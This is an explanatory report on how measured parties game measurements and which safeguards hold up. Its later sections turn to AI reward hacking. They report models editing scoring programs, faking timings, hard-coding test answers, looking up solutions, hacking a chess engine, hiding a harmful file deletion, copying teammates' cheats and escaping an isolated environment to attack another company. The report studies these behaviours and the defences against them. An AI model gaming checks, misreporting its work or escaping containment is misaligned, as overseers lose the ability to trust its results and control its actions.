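Over-reporting of new patients fell by 20%, and under-reporting of interruptions fell by 25%. On these figures, most of the misreporting continued, although J-PAL describes the technology as leaving "little room for misreporting".

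More accurate records cut workers' bonuses, reducing their income by 7%, but the workers were no less satisfied with their jobs. J-PAL thinks they accepted the readers because they no longer had to check patients' treatment cards by hand. More than 75% of the centres were still using the readers five months after they were introduced, and Bossuroy and colleagues found that the benefits lasted.

The bonus for new patients also caused a problem that accurate records alone would not solve. *Fighting tuberculosis through community based counsellors* (Bossuroy, Delavallade and Pons, 2016) describes an earlier trial with 75 of the charity's workers, in which some were randomly assigned to this bonus and others to a fixed salary. Those on the bonus reported 24% more new patients, though the estimate was imprecise and some of those patients may not have been real. The number of patients who abandoned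 treatment roughly doubled from a very low level. Workers' answers suggested they had spent more time finding patients and less time making sure existing ones took their pills.

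## Which safeguards held up across these cases?

The best-supported safeguards take control of the measurement away from the people who profit from it, as sealed cameras did in Rajasthan's schools and assigned auditors did for Gujarat's factories. Caps on carbon credits also limited the damage while they were in place. The evidence that large penalties work is much weaker.

### What counts as holding up

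A safeguard held up if an independent source shows that the measurement became more accurate, the improvement lasted, and the gaming didn't move elsewhere. The nurses' time stamps in Rajasthan didn't meet this standard because the improvement in attendance faded after several months.

Displacement is the hardest part to check, because researchers have to look in places the safeguard doesn't cover. *Down to the Wire* (Ahmad, Ali and colleagues, 2025) provides partial evidence from a study of power theft in Karachi. The utility replaced bare overhead wires, which people can hook onto, with bundled cables that make illegal connections harder. Losses fell, mainly because people used less unbilled electricity. The number of formal customers and their billed use both rose, which suggests that some of the people who had been stealing power began paying for it. Others may have moved their theft to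 streets that still had bare wires.

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomised trial of inspections of vendors in Chile who sold illegal fish. Mystery shoppers checked what the vendors were really selling. Unpredictable inspections worked better than those on a predictable schedule. Very frequent inspections were meant to stop vendors from shifting their sales to other days or markets, but they backfired because the vendors learned faster how to avoid fines.

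| Safeguard | Main cases | Result | Strength of evidence | Gaming left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant devices | Teachers' cameras and nurses' time stamps in Rajasthan; Karachi cables; Chinese air monitors | Teacher absence halved, but nurses' attendance gains vanished; power losses fell; reported pollution rose 35% | Strong for the cameras, mixed overall | Staging near the sensor; false excuses; tampering by insiders |
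| Independent checks | Transformer meters in British Columbia; neighbouring air stations in Xi'an | Power theft fell by over 80%; comparison with other stations exposed tampering | Moderate, with no comparison group in Canada | Tampering with both measurements |
| Auditors not paid by the measured party | Factory audits in Gujarat | False passes fell by about 80% and factories polluted less | Strong, but one trial tested several changes together | Running cleaner on audit day; filing no audit |
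| Caps on what can be credited | Plants that burned waste gas in China, Mexico and Russia | Errors nearly cancelled out under caps; waste jumped in Russia without them | Moderate, because the baselines are estimates | Producing extra waste up to the cap, or before the payer sets it |
| Measuring closer to the true quantity | Cookstove projects that metered fuel or recorded its sale | 1.5 times too many credits, against 9.2 times in the whole sample | Weak, from three projects | Altered meter data; using the old stove as well |
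| Unpredictable measurement | Fish vendors in Chile; US air monitors | Unpredictable inspections cut illegal sales more; US pollution dipped on announced measuring days | Strong in Chile, indirect in the US | Permanent tampering; claiming that a device failed |
| Penalties | US electricity markets; air monitors in Xi'an and Linfen | Some very large fines; tampering in Linfen continued after the Xi'an prison sentences | Weak, because no comparison isolates the penalty | Any scheme with a low chance of detection |

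Only the teachers' cameras clearly passed the whole test, because unannounced visits showed a gain that lasted 30 months and no drop in teaching during class.

### Where gaming continued

The Gujarat audits came close to holding up, but they could not cover factories that filed no audit. Duflo and colleagues report that about 30% of eligible plants submitted nothing in a typical year, under both the old system and the new one. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, while others accepted the risk of a penalty.

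The state's pollution regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 but did not introduce them until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds impact evaluations. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the officials can choose who audits which factory, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. But the evidence that audits became more accurate comes from the two-year trial, and the statewide scheme may work better or worse.

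China's automatic monitors made reported pollution more accurate but did not end the manipulation. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared official readings in five cities with those from monitors at US diplomatic buildings. They concluded that some local governments misreported data between 2015 and 2017, particularly on highly polluted days. Officials who want to escape blame have the most reason to interfere on those days, and a check of yearly averages could easily miss the misreporting.

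The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), the US environment agency's internal watchdog, concluded that predictable, intermittent monitoring had led to under-reported pollution. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), soot levels were about 9% higher when monitors on a one-in-three-day schedule were off, and about 4% higher when monitors that normally ran every day went down. Daily measurement removes the gaps announced in advance, but the agency still has to ask why a monitor stopped.

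### Caps last only as long as the payer keeps them

Russia's waste-gas plants provide unusually clear evidence for caps because safeguards were dropped partway through. Two projects dropped their limits in June 2011, retroactive to January 2010, even though the incentive to make extra waste had already drawn wide attention. Waste production jumped in the second quarter of 2011. According to *Has JI reduced GHG emissions?* (2015), a review of the scheme, 66% to 79% of the credits the four plants earned without safeguards were excess. Refrigerant production could not explain the extra waste, most of which came from running the process less cleanly.

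The plants' auditor did not object, nor did it flag data that could not be right, such as periods in which a project reported burning more HFC-23 than it had generated. An earlier auditor had confirmed that the plants were destroying some of the gas before the scheme began, but the later one confirmed that they had destroyed none before then.

A payer may also have a reason to reward behavior it would rather prevent. *Perverse incentives under the CDM: a comment* (Calel, 2011) describes a plant that is worth running only if it can earn credits. Suppose it produces 100 tonnes of waste gas a year and an incinerator could destroy 90. The regulator would prefer that the plant never ran. But once it is running, it will emit 100 tonnes if the regulator refuses the credits and only 10 if the regulator grants them, so the regulator grants them. The developer foresees this and runs the plant.

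Calel argues that repeating the game doesn't help, because a developer who always goes ahead does best every time. The remedy is to make the refusal binding in advance or to pay for the incinerators directly from an international fund. In practice, regulators were sometimes firmer than this model predicts. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, note that the UN scheme's rules for these plants generally became stricter over five versions.

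### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose someone gains *g* by gaming and has a chance *p* of being caught. If caught, they repay *g* and also pay a penalty *F*. They keep *g* with probability 1 − *p* and lose *F* with probability *p*, so on average they make

(1 − p) × g − p × F = g − p × (g + F)

Gaming pays when this is positive, which means when

p < g ÷ (g + F)

With a gain of $100 and a penalty of $200, the threshold is 100 ÷ 300, or one third. Gaming earns $40 on average at a 20% chance of detection and loses $20 on average at 40%. If people who are caught only have to repay the gain, *F* is zero and gaming makes money on average unless detection is certain.

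The settlements in US electricity markets imply very different answers to how likely detection must be for a penalty to deter gaming. If the money each firm returned was its whole gain, a penalty like Enerwise's would deter gaming at any detection chance above about 3%. The threshold is 22% for Rumford Paper, 39% for Voltus and 82% for Linde. These figures are rough, since the firms negotiated the amounts and may have gained more or less than they returned. But on these estimates, a firm that expected Linde's terms would still have profited on average from gaming if the regulator caught half of all offenders.

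The formula assumes that *p* is a known number, but in several cases detection depended on luck. An anonymous tip led investigators to Ketchup Caddy, and people in Baltimore happened to notice the lights in an empty stadium. A payer can't arrange for more tips, and nobody can work out afterwards how likely they were.

Random re-checks let the payer control *p*. The 20% rate in Gujarat is below the one-third threshold, but a repeat offender's risk of being re-checked grows with each factory. If an auditor invents readings at ten factories, and each has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that all ten escape is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

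The formula also fails if nobody collects the full penalty, as happened with the Maine consultancy. If the payer in the example recovers only $20 of the $200, the threshold rises from 33% to 83%. Long before the Gujarat trial, auditors there could already lose their certification for filing false reports. But the regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it barely reviewed them, and the threat had little effect.

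People respond to how likely they think a check is, which may differ from how likely it really is. Near the end of the Gujarat trial, Duflo and colleagues re-checked some factories under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect it. Auditors who had recently had a client re-checked then reported more accurately at other factories under the old system. Auditors working under the new system already expected re-checks and didn't change their reporting. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that secret checks deter people only after they hear about them.

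### Does detection or severity deter more?

Even in the formula, doubling the chance of detection reduces the profit from cheating more than doubling the penalty does. If someone gains $100 by cheating and has a 20% chance of being caught, repaying the gain and paying a $200 penalty, their average profit is $40. Doubling the penalty cuts that to zero. Doubling the chance of detection turns it into a $20 loss, because the offender also has to repay the gain more often.

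*Deterrence*, Nagin's review of research on ordinary crime, likewise concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions face 25 years or more in prison for a third. One study found that their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of similar people with one such conviction, a modest effect for such a long sentence. Another study, in Florida, found no clear drop in offending at 18, when much harsher adult penalties begin to apply.

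Severity still matters up to a point. In a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, the threat of jail got many more people to pay. The jail terms were short, but the threat was immediate and very likely to be carried out. Nagin takes this to mean that the consequence has to be unpleasant but needn't be extreme.

This evidence comes mostly from individuals facing prison. A company with lawyers and accountants may weigh a fine more carefully than an 18-year-old weighs a prison sentence, so the size of the penalty could matter more in an electricity market. Duflo and colleagues cite a closer comparison, hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires. Higher wages gave staff there more to lose if they were caught taking bribes, but the raises reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

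### Gaming that nobody detects

The record contains only the gaming that somebody noticed, so it distorts any comparison of methods. Suppose there are 50 crude schemes and 50 subtle ones, and investigators catch half of the crude ones but only two of the subtle ones. The record would then contain 25 crude schemes and two subtle ones, and a reader would conclude that people who game measurements mostly use crude methods, such as cutting wires and stuffing cotton into samplers. A safeguard that stopped every crude scheme would seem to solve almost the whole problem, but all 50 subtle schemes would continue.

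The same problem appears in a dispute about carbon auditors. Coglianese and Giles examined 95 projects registered with Verra that earlier research had identified as greatly overstating their benefits, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025). All of them had passed an outside audit (Giles and Coglianese, 2025, *Flawed third-party audits undermine the credibility of carbon offset markets*). Verra replied in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers had picked projects they already knew to be overstated, out of 2,485. Verra is right that this sample can't show how often audits fail. But it does show that an audit doesn't guarantee that a project is sound, and the other 2,390 projects' absence from the list doesn't show that they are sound either.

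Missing cases can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. A firm deterred from gaming by the fear of a fine never appears in an enforcement file, so the files show only the failures of deterrence. Measuring a random sample avoids both problems. Because the re-checks in Gujarat did not start from a list of suspects, they could be used to estimate how many audits were false.

### What safeguards cost honest participants

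Better measurement costs money even where nobody cheats. The Gujarat trial paid auditors nearly twice the usual price, and the re-checks cost extra. Simply sending more inspectors was poor value in a related Gujarat study. The regulator had to inspect and threaten many additional plants to get a few to clean up, according to the study's grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants.

A government may reasonably choose a weaker safeguard that is easier to run. In the 2019 version of their Chilean study, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak reported that a consumer information campaign achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme and was almost as cost-effective. The government expanded the campaign.

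Strict rules can also shut out people who did nothing wrong, such as cookstove users in villages too remote for meters.

Automated detection carries a similar risk of punishing honest people when cheating is rare. Suppose 20 of an insurer's 1,000 customers cheat, and its software flags 90% of the cheats and 5% of the honest customers. It flags 18 cheats and 49 honest customers. If the insurer cancelled all 67 policies, nearly three-quarters of the people it punished would be innocent. It would do better to check those 67 customers again, using different data.

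## How do AI systems game rewards they can influence?

AI developers train many models using a computed score called the reward. The developer corresponds to the payer, the model to the measured party, and the work the developer wants done to the true quantity.

Models game these scores mostly in software. They exploit badly written tests, look up answers they were supposed to work out, and sometimes change the program that scores their work. In results published in December 2026, one model cheated in 0.8% of test runs and another in 62.8%. There is much less evidence of AI systems fooling physical sensors the way people did in Colorado and Xi'an.

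### How training makes a shortcut more common

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and gets a score for each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. The score doesn't show how the model earned it, so training reinforces shortcuts that score well in the same way it reinforces good work.

Suppose a model writes a program honestly in 90% of its attempts and takes a shortcut in 10%. Honest programs pass the test 30% of the time and shortcuts pass 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 270 honest programs and 80 shortcuts pass. If the next version of the model copies the mix among the passing attempts, it takes the shortcut 80 ÷ 350 = 23% of the time. Over the next three rounds, this share rises to 44%, 68% and 85%. Real training moves in smaller steps but in the same direction.

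Esch had to think of covering a rain gauge, but a model can find a shortcut by chance. Training can reinforce the shortcut only if the model tries it at least once. The shortcut spreads faster when the task is hard. If only 5% of the honest programs passed, the shortcut's share would rise from 10% to 64% in one round.

An AI system's score can come from software tests, a sensor, people's ratings or another model's grade. Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, that most such measures are stand-ins. Ratings stand in for helpful conversation, for example, and passed tests for working code. When a person or a model grades the answers, a wrong answer that convinces the grader gets the same score as a right one.

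### Reward hacking, reward tampering and measurement tampering

*Reward hacking* is the broadest of the three terms researchers use for AI systems gaming their rewards. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) defines it as optimising a reward signal at the expense of what the designer intended.

*Reward tampering* is narrower, because the AI system interferes with the process that produces the reward instead of only exploiting a flaw in it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first circulated in 2019) divides this into two problems. The system can change the program that turns information into a score, or it can feed the unchanged program false information about the world, which is *measurement tampering*. The paper's term for this second problem is "RF-input tampering", where RF stands for reward function, the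 rule that calculates the reward.

The five forms of gaming have rough counterparts in AI. These examples are invented:

| Form of gaming | AI example | AI term |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tampering | A coding agent changes the marking program so that every answer passes | Reward tampering |
| Staging | A cleaning robot holds a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera | Measurement tampering |
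| Baseline inflation | An agent rewarded for speeding up a program first slows the original down | Reward hacking |
| Selective counting | An agent rewarded for its average result leaves out the runs that failed | Reward hacking |
| Record falsification | An agent writes "passed" in the log that sets its reward, without running the test | Measurement tampering |

Writing a program that contains only the answers to the test's questions is a form of reward hacking closest to staging. The program doesn't tamper with the test, which correctly records right answers, but it would fail on any other question.

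The photograph raises the same difficulty as the cake pan on the Colorado gauge, because the camera still correctly shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering by the link between the observation and the facts that matter for the task. The photograph counts as tampering because it breaks the link between the camera's image and the dirt on the floor.

### The agent with fake diamonds

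Everitt and colleagues illustrate measurement tampering with a small grid. The agent moves between squares and can push objects, and its designers want it to push a diamond into a goal area. It sees only four nearby squares. At each step, its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. But one special square adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture stuck to a camera lens, and the picture stays there as the agent moves around. In simplified form,

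observation = view(true state, condition of the lens)

reward = diamonds in the goal area, according to the observation

The agent can raise its reward by changing the true state, which means moving the diamond, or by changing the condition of the lens.

Suppose the agent needs two steps to push the real diamond into place, and then earns 1 per step. To tamper, it needs ten steps to cover its view with four fake diamonds and walk to the goal area, and then earns 4 per step if the goal area fills the view. Over 50 steps, pushing the real diamond earns 48 and tampering earns 160. Over 12 steps, pushing the real diamond earns 10 and tampering earns 8. An agent therefore has more reason to tamper if it can plan further ahead or find the special square sooner.

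If an agent's reward comes from the camera it uses to see, it has some reason not to cover the lens, because then it can't see what it is doing. That reason disappears if the reward comes from a separate camera that the agent doesn't need.

Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams of every route by which an action can affect the reward. If no route runs through the lens, the agent has nothing to gain by tampering with it. If one does, the agent may gain, but tampering could still be too difficult or add too little reward to be worthwhile.

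In a related example, the agent can change the reward rule itself. The rule mistakenly rewards collecting rocks instead of diamonds, and a user will correct it if the agent walks past. The agent can avoid the user, or step on squares that switch the value of each object. It gets the most reward by making both rocks and diamonds valuable and collecting them all.

### Paying for the agent's best estimate

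To address the fake diamonds, Everitt and colleagues examine Hibbard's 2012 proposal to base the reward on the agent's best estimate of the true state. An agent needs such an estimate to plan well, and builds it from everything it has seen and done. If it has stuck four pictures to its lens, it should still estimate that the goal area contains no diamonds, so it earns 0. If it pushes the real diamond in, it earns 1, and adding pictures doesn't increase the reward.

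The fix works only if observations sometimes reveal the truth. In the grid, the lens starts clean, and adding a fifth fake object clears the view again. An agent that keeps track of the real diamond will therefore better predict what it will see. If nothing ever exposed the fakes, the agent would have no reason to distinguish them from real diamonds.

The reward function must also interpret the estimate correctly. An AI system stores its estimate as numbers, and the same numbers can mean different things in different systems. The pair (0.9, 0.1) might mean 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area, or 90% confidence that it isn't. If the reward function misreads some estimates, the agent can gain reward by getting into states that produce them.

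The agent must also have no incentive to change how it forms its estimates. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no such incentive if it plans as if it will always use its current estimation method, the reward function stays fixed, and the method affects the world only through the agent's actions.

A crop insurer could not base ranchers' payments on their private beliefs about the rain, because it cannot see those beliefs. Basing an AI system's rewards on its beliefs is less far-fetched, because a developer can inspect the numbers inside the system. But those numbers are difficult to interpret reliably, and Everitt and colleagues left turning the principle into practical training methods to later work.

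For the agent that can change the reward rule, they examine a different fix, proposed by Schmidhuber in 2007, in which the agent should judge its plans by its current rule so that it gains nothing from making the rule more generous. But if the agent also anticipates how a new rule would change its later behaviour, it will avoid the user's correction and keep collecting rocks. An agent that ignores how its behaviour would change lets the user correct it and then collects diamonds.

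### Editing the score

AI models sometimes tamper with their scores outside these toy examples too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 tasks in software development and AI research. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, HCAST. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on another set, RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run.

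On one task, o3 had to write a fast program. The scoring software had already calculated the correct answer, and o3's program found and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time. Interfering with the timing was measurement tampering, because it falsified the measured speed without changing the scoring rule. On another task, o3 tampered with the reward function itself by replacing the scoring program with one that always gave full marks.

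The models weren't in training during these tests, so their scores earned them no reward. METR takes the cheating as a sign that they learned to cheat when training rewarded it. Cheating may have been more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring program, but the tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different.

METR may have missed many cases. It used two methods to find suspicious runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then checked them by hand. One method looked for unusually high scores, and the other had an AI model read the record of each run. Both methods found the same two cases of cheating, but only the AI model found another two, and only the score search found a fifth.

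In many cases o3 could recognise that it was cheating. After o3 planned the shortcut on the fast-program task, METR asked it whether this was what the user intended, and it answered "no" all ten times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with real-world research, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

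People doing the same tasks earned money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. It was easier to start the clock late, and a few did. If METR had prevented this, more of them might have tampered with the scoring.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a more contrived experiment by Palisade Research, in which models played chess against a program they couldn't beat. o3 never won a normal game but hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, tried this in 36% of 123 runs. Cheating was the only realistic way to win, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat on tasks they can complete honestly.

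### Faulty tests and borrowed answers

A model can also get full marks without touching the scoring software. Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, either by writing the expected answers into the program or by editing the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly.

AI models also commonly cheat by looking up the answer. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security firm Dreadnode. When the models weren't told not to cheat, they cheated in 37.1% of their successful runs, and all but one cheated at least once. They searched the web for published solutions or read the answers from the test's systems. On average, they passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved 26.1% without cheating, so the pass rate overstated their honest performance by about 60%.

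An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of the records from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Part of this gap may come from how the rates were calculated, since Kouremetis's 37.1% is a share of successful runs only.

In the Dreadnode study, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when models received strict instructions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. But four models cheated more, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's systems.

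The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also checked models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, which required them to hack a simulated system within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models didn't cheat noticeably more or less often, so AISI thinks how a developer trains a model matters a great deal. When asked afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time.

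AISI had set up one task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's testing systems. It failed and did no damage. As with the chess program, cheating was the only way to succeed.

### Deceiving a sensor

It is much harder to say how often AI systems fool physical sensors. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Their grid explains why an agent might do this, but not how often it happens.

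Most evaluations of current models involve coding and computer security, where the tests, answers and scores are all software that an agent may be able to access. o3's interference with the timing is the closest of these cases to fooling a sensor. A robot rewarded based on camera images would have different opportunities to game its reward, so we can't infer from the rates for coding agents how often a robot would stage what its camera records.

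### Large differences between models

The most recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company. Its benchmark counts how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists results for 20 models. Each model faced 25 scenarios and repeated each version five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
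|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the best models is less certain, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

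Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, so its rates aren't directly comparable with METR's. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The agent reached its stated goal by harming another team, but it didn't edit a score or fool a test.

A low rate of cheating may also depend on how hard the tasks are. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check or inferring the answer from related files. According to a summary of the results, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. In 72% of cases of cheating, the model explicitly justified the shortcut in its written reasoning, often as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

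Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often AI systems game their rewards in everyday use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of the 3,607 reports as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. The reports are unverified, and there is no count of the tasks that went well.

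### Copying a colleague's shortcut

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments to see whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could therefore submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report that it couldn't complete the task.

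Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each teammate's code from the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A weakness of this comparison is that the cheats came from real teammates, so they may have appeared mostly on problems where cheating was easy. Vaid avoided this in other experiments by choosing what the record contained. In those experiments, one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra.

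The 44% starting rate is far above the 7% for agents working alone, even though the record contained no cheats. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The ban on cheating still applied. Agents working alone who read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents with an empty record who didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68.

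An accepted cheat could spread because agents take its acceptance as permission, or because it shows them how to pass an otherwise impossible test. The evidence supports both explanations. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the stated verdict mattered. But most agents still copied code they knew had been rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

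Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the accepted cheat. This result may not hold for Anthropic's other models. Vaid tested only one, and cites a study by Hu and co-authors in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheat and let each agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents cheated in the end. In smaller teams, 20% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted.

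Cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents who had never seen one accepted. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. But in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

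Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results show that a cheat can spread very easily, but not how often a first cheat appears in real teams of agents.

### Does learning to cheat have wider effects?

The agents in Vaid's experiments learned the shortcut during a task, and their underlying models didn't change. If training rewards cheating, the effects could last longer. In 2025 MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Misalignment means that a model's behaviour conflicts with what its developers want, and "production RL" is the reinforcement learning that companies use for their commercial models. Vaid cites the study as one of several in which cheating learned on some tasks spread to unrelated ones. Faisal describes another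 Anthropic study, published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a more artificial experiment that points to the same conclusion. A model trained on examples of fairly harmless cheating also cheated in situations where doing so required causing serious harm and avoiding oversight. The researchers treat this as limited evidence, partly because the model may have realised it was in a test.

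In July 2026, AI agents looking for a better score broke into another company's systems. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July. An OpenAI technical report later found that training had inadvertently taught the models to cheat and to communicate, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

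## Which of these safeguards work for AI rewards?

The safeguards that worked best on people took control of the measurement away from those who profit from it, and similar methods look the most promising for AI. In one simulated world, an agent could move the objects that stored its score, and it tampered with them in 78% of runs. A training method that removes the gain from tampering cut this to 6%.

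Penalties are riskier because training reinforces any cheating that the monitor misses. A model penalised only when it is caught can learn to cheat less visibly. Rogero concludes that researchers have not yet found a solution that keeps working as models become more capable. Most of the tests below used small models or artificial tasks.

### Graders the agent can't reach

A coding agent often works on the same computer as the tests that grade it, so it may be able to change them. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) moves the grading to where the agent can't change it. A separate program records each command the agent runs and adds a digital signature, which stops matching if anyone alters the record. After the run, a grader with no network connection uses only the signed record and the final state of the systems the agent worked on, not the agent's own account of what happened.

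One task was to replace a leaked access key without opening a file that held other services' secrets. Three Claude models opened the file in 11 of 24 runs. A grader that checked only the end result would have missed this, because opening the file changed nothing. The models usually opened it while searching the whole project for leftover copies of the leaked key, and some filtered the file out of the search results. They may have taken "do not open" to mean "do not display", which would make this closer to an error than to gaming. Ghosh then added a paragraph that listed the files the agent could search and ruled out wider searches, even if the agent filtered the results. No model opened the file in the next 24 runs.

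Ghosh also tests the graders themselves. Each must give full marks to honest solutions and zero to scripted cheats, 40 in all. This exposed several flaws, and Ghosh turned most of them into new scripted cheats. One early version, for example, accepted a faked test result. Claude Opus 5.5 later completed 127 runs on eight tasks without taking any shortcut that a grader would have rewarded. But nobody has trained a model against these graders, which would be a much harder test, and Ghosh's company licenses further tasks commercially.

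Isolation works only if the developer can separate the work from the grading. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) points out that this is fairly easy for a robot in a closed room whose reward comes from a computer elsewhere. It is much harder for a personal assistant whose reward is the user's satisfaction, because the assistant has to talk to the user to do its job. It could, for example, steer the user towards addictive games and then earn high ratings for satisfying the tastes it had created.

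### Asking about a different action

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) assume that the agent can influence all of its feedback, and they try to remove the benefit of doing so. The feedback they use is approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action would be, counting its later consequences.

In ordinary training, the agent takes an action and receives a score for that same action. If the action corrupts the score, the corrupted score counts in the action's favour. Decoupled approval breaks this link in four steps:

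1. The agent picks two actions independently, each in the way it would normally choose what to do.
2. It carries out the first action.
3. It asks the supervisor to rate the second.
4. Training makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the rating. The first action gets no credit or blame.

Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 5, or press a button that adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. The supervisor rates pressing the button 0. The agent currently does each half the time, so it receives these ratings:

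| | Agent works | Agent presses the button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about working | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Asks about pressing the button | 0 | 10 | 5 |

An ordinary agent asks only about the action it has just taken. It gets 5 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button. Under decoupled approval, the agent compares the averages and learns to work. Pressing the button raises both averages equally, so the gap between them is still 5, as it would be without the button.

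The general argument takes one line. If *a* is the action carried out and *k* the action asked about, then

observed rating = true rating of *k* + corruption caused by *a*

The agent chooses *a* and *k* independently, so the average corruption is the same for every *k*. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is therefore the same as it would be with uncorrupted feedback. This works even if the supervisor doesn't recognise the tampering.

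Having a person rate every action before the agent takes it would give similar protection, since an action can't corrupt a rating that already exists. But the agent would have to wait for the person at every step, whereas decoupled approval allows the rating to arrive later.

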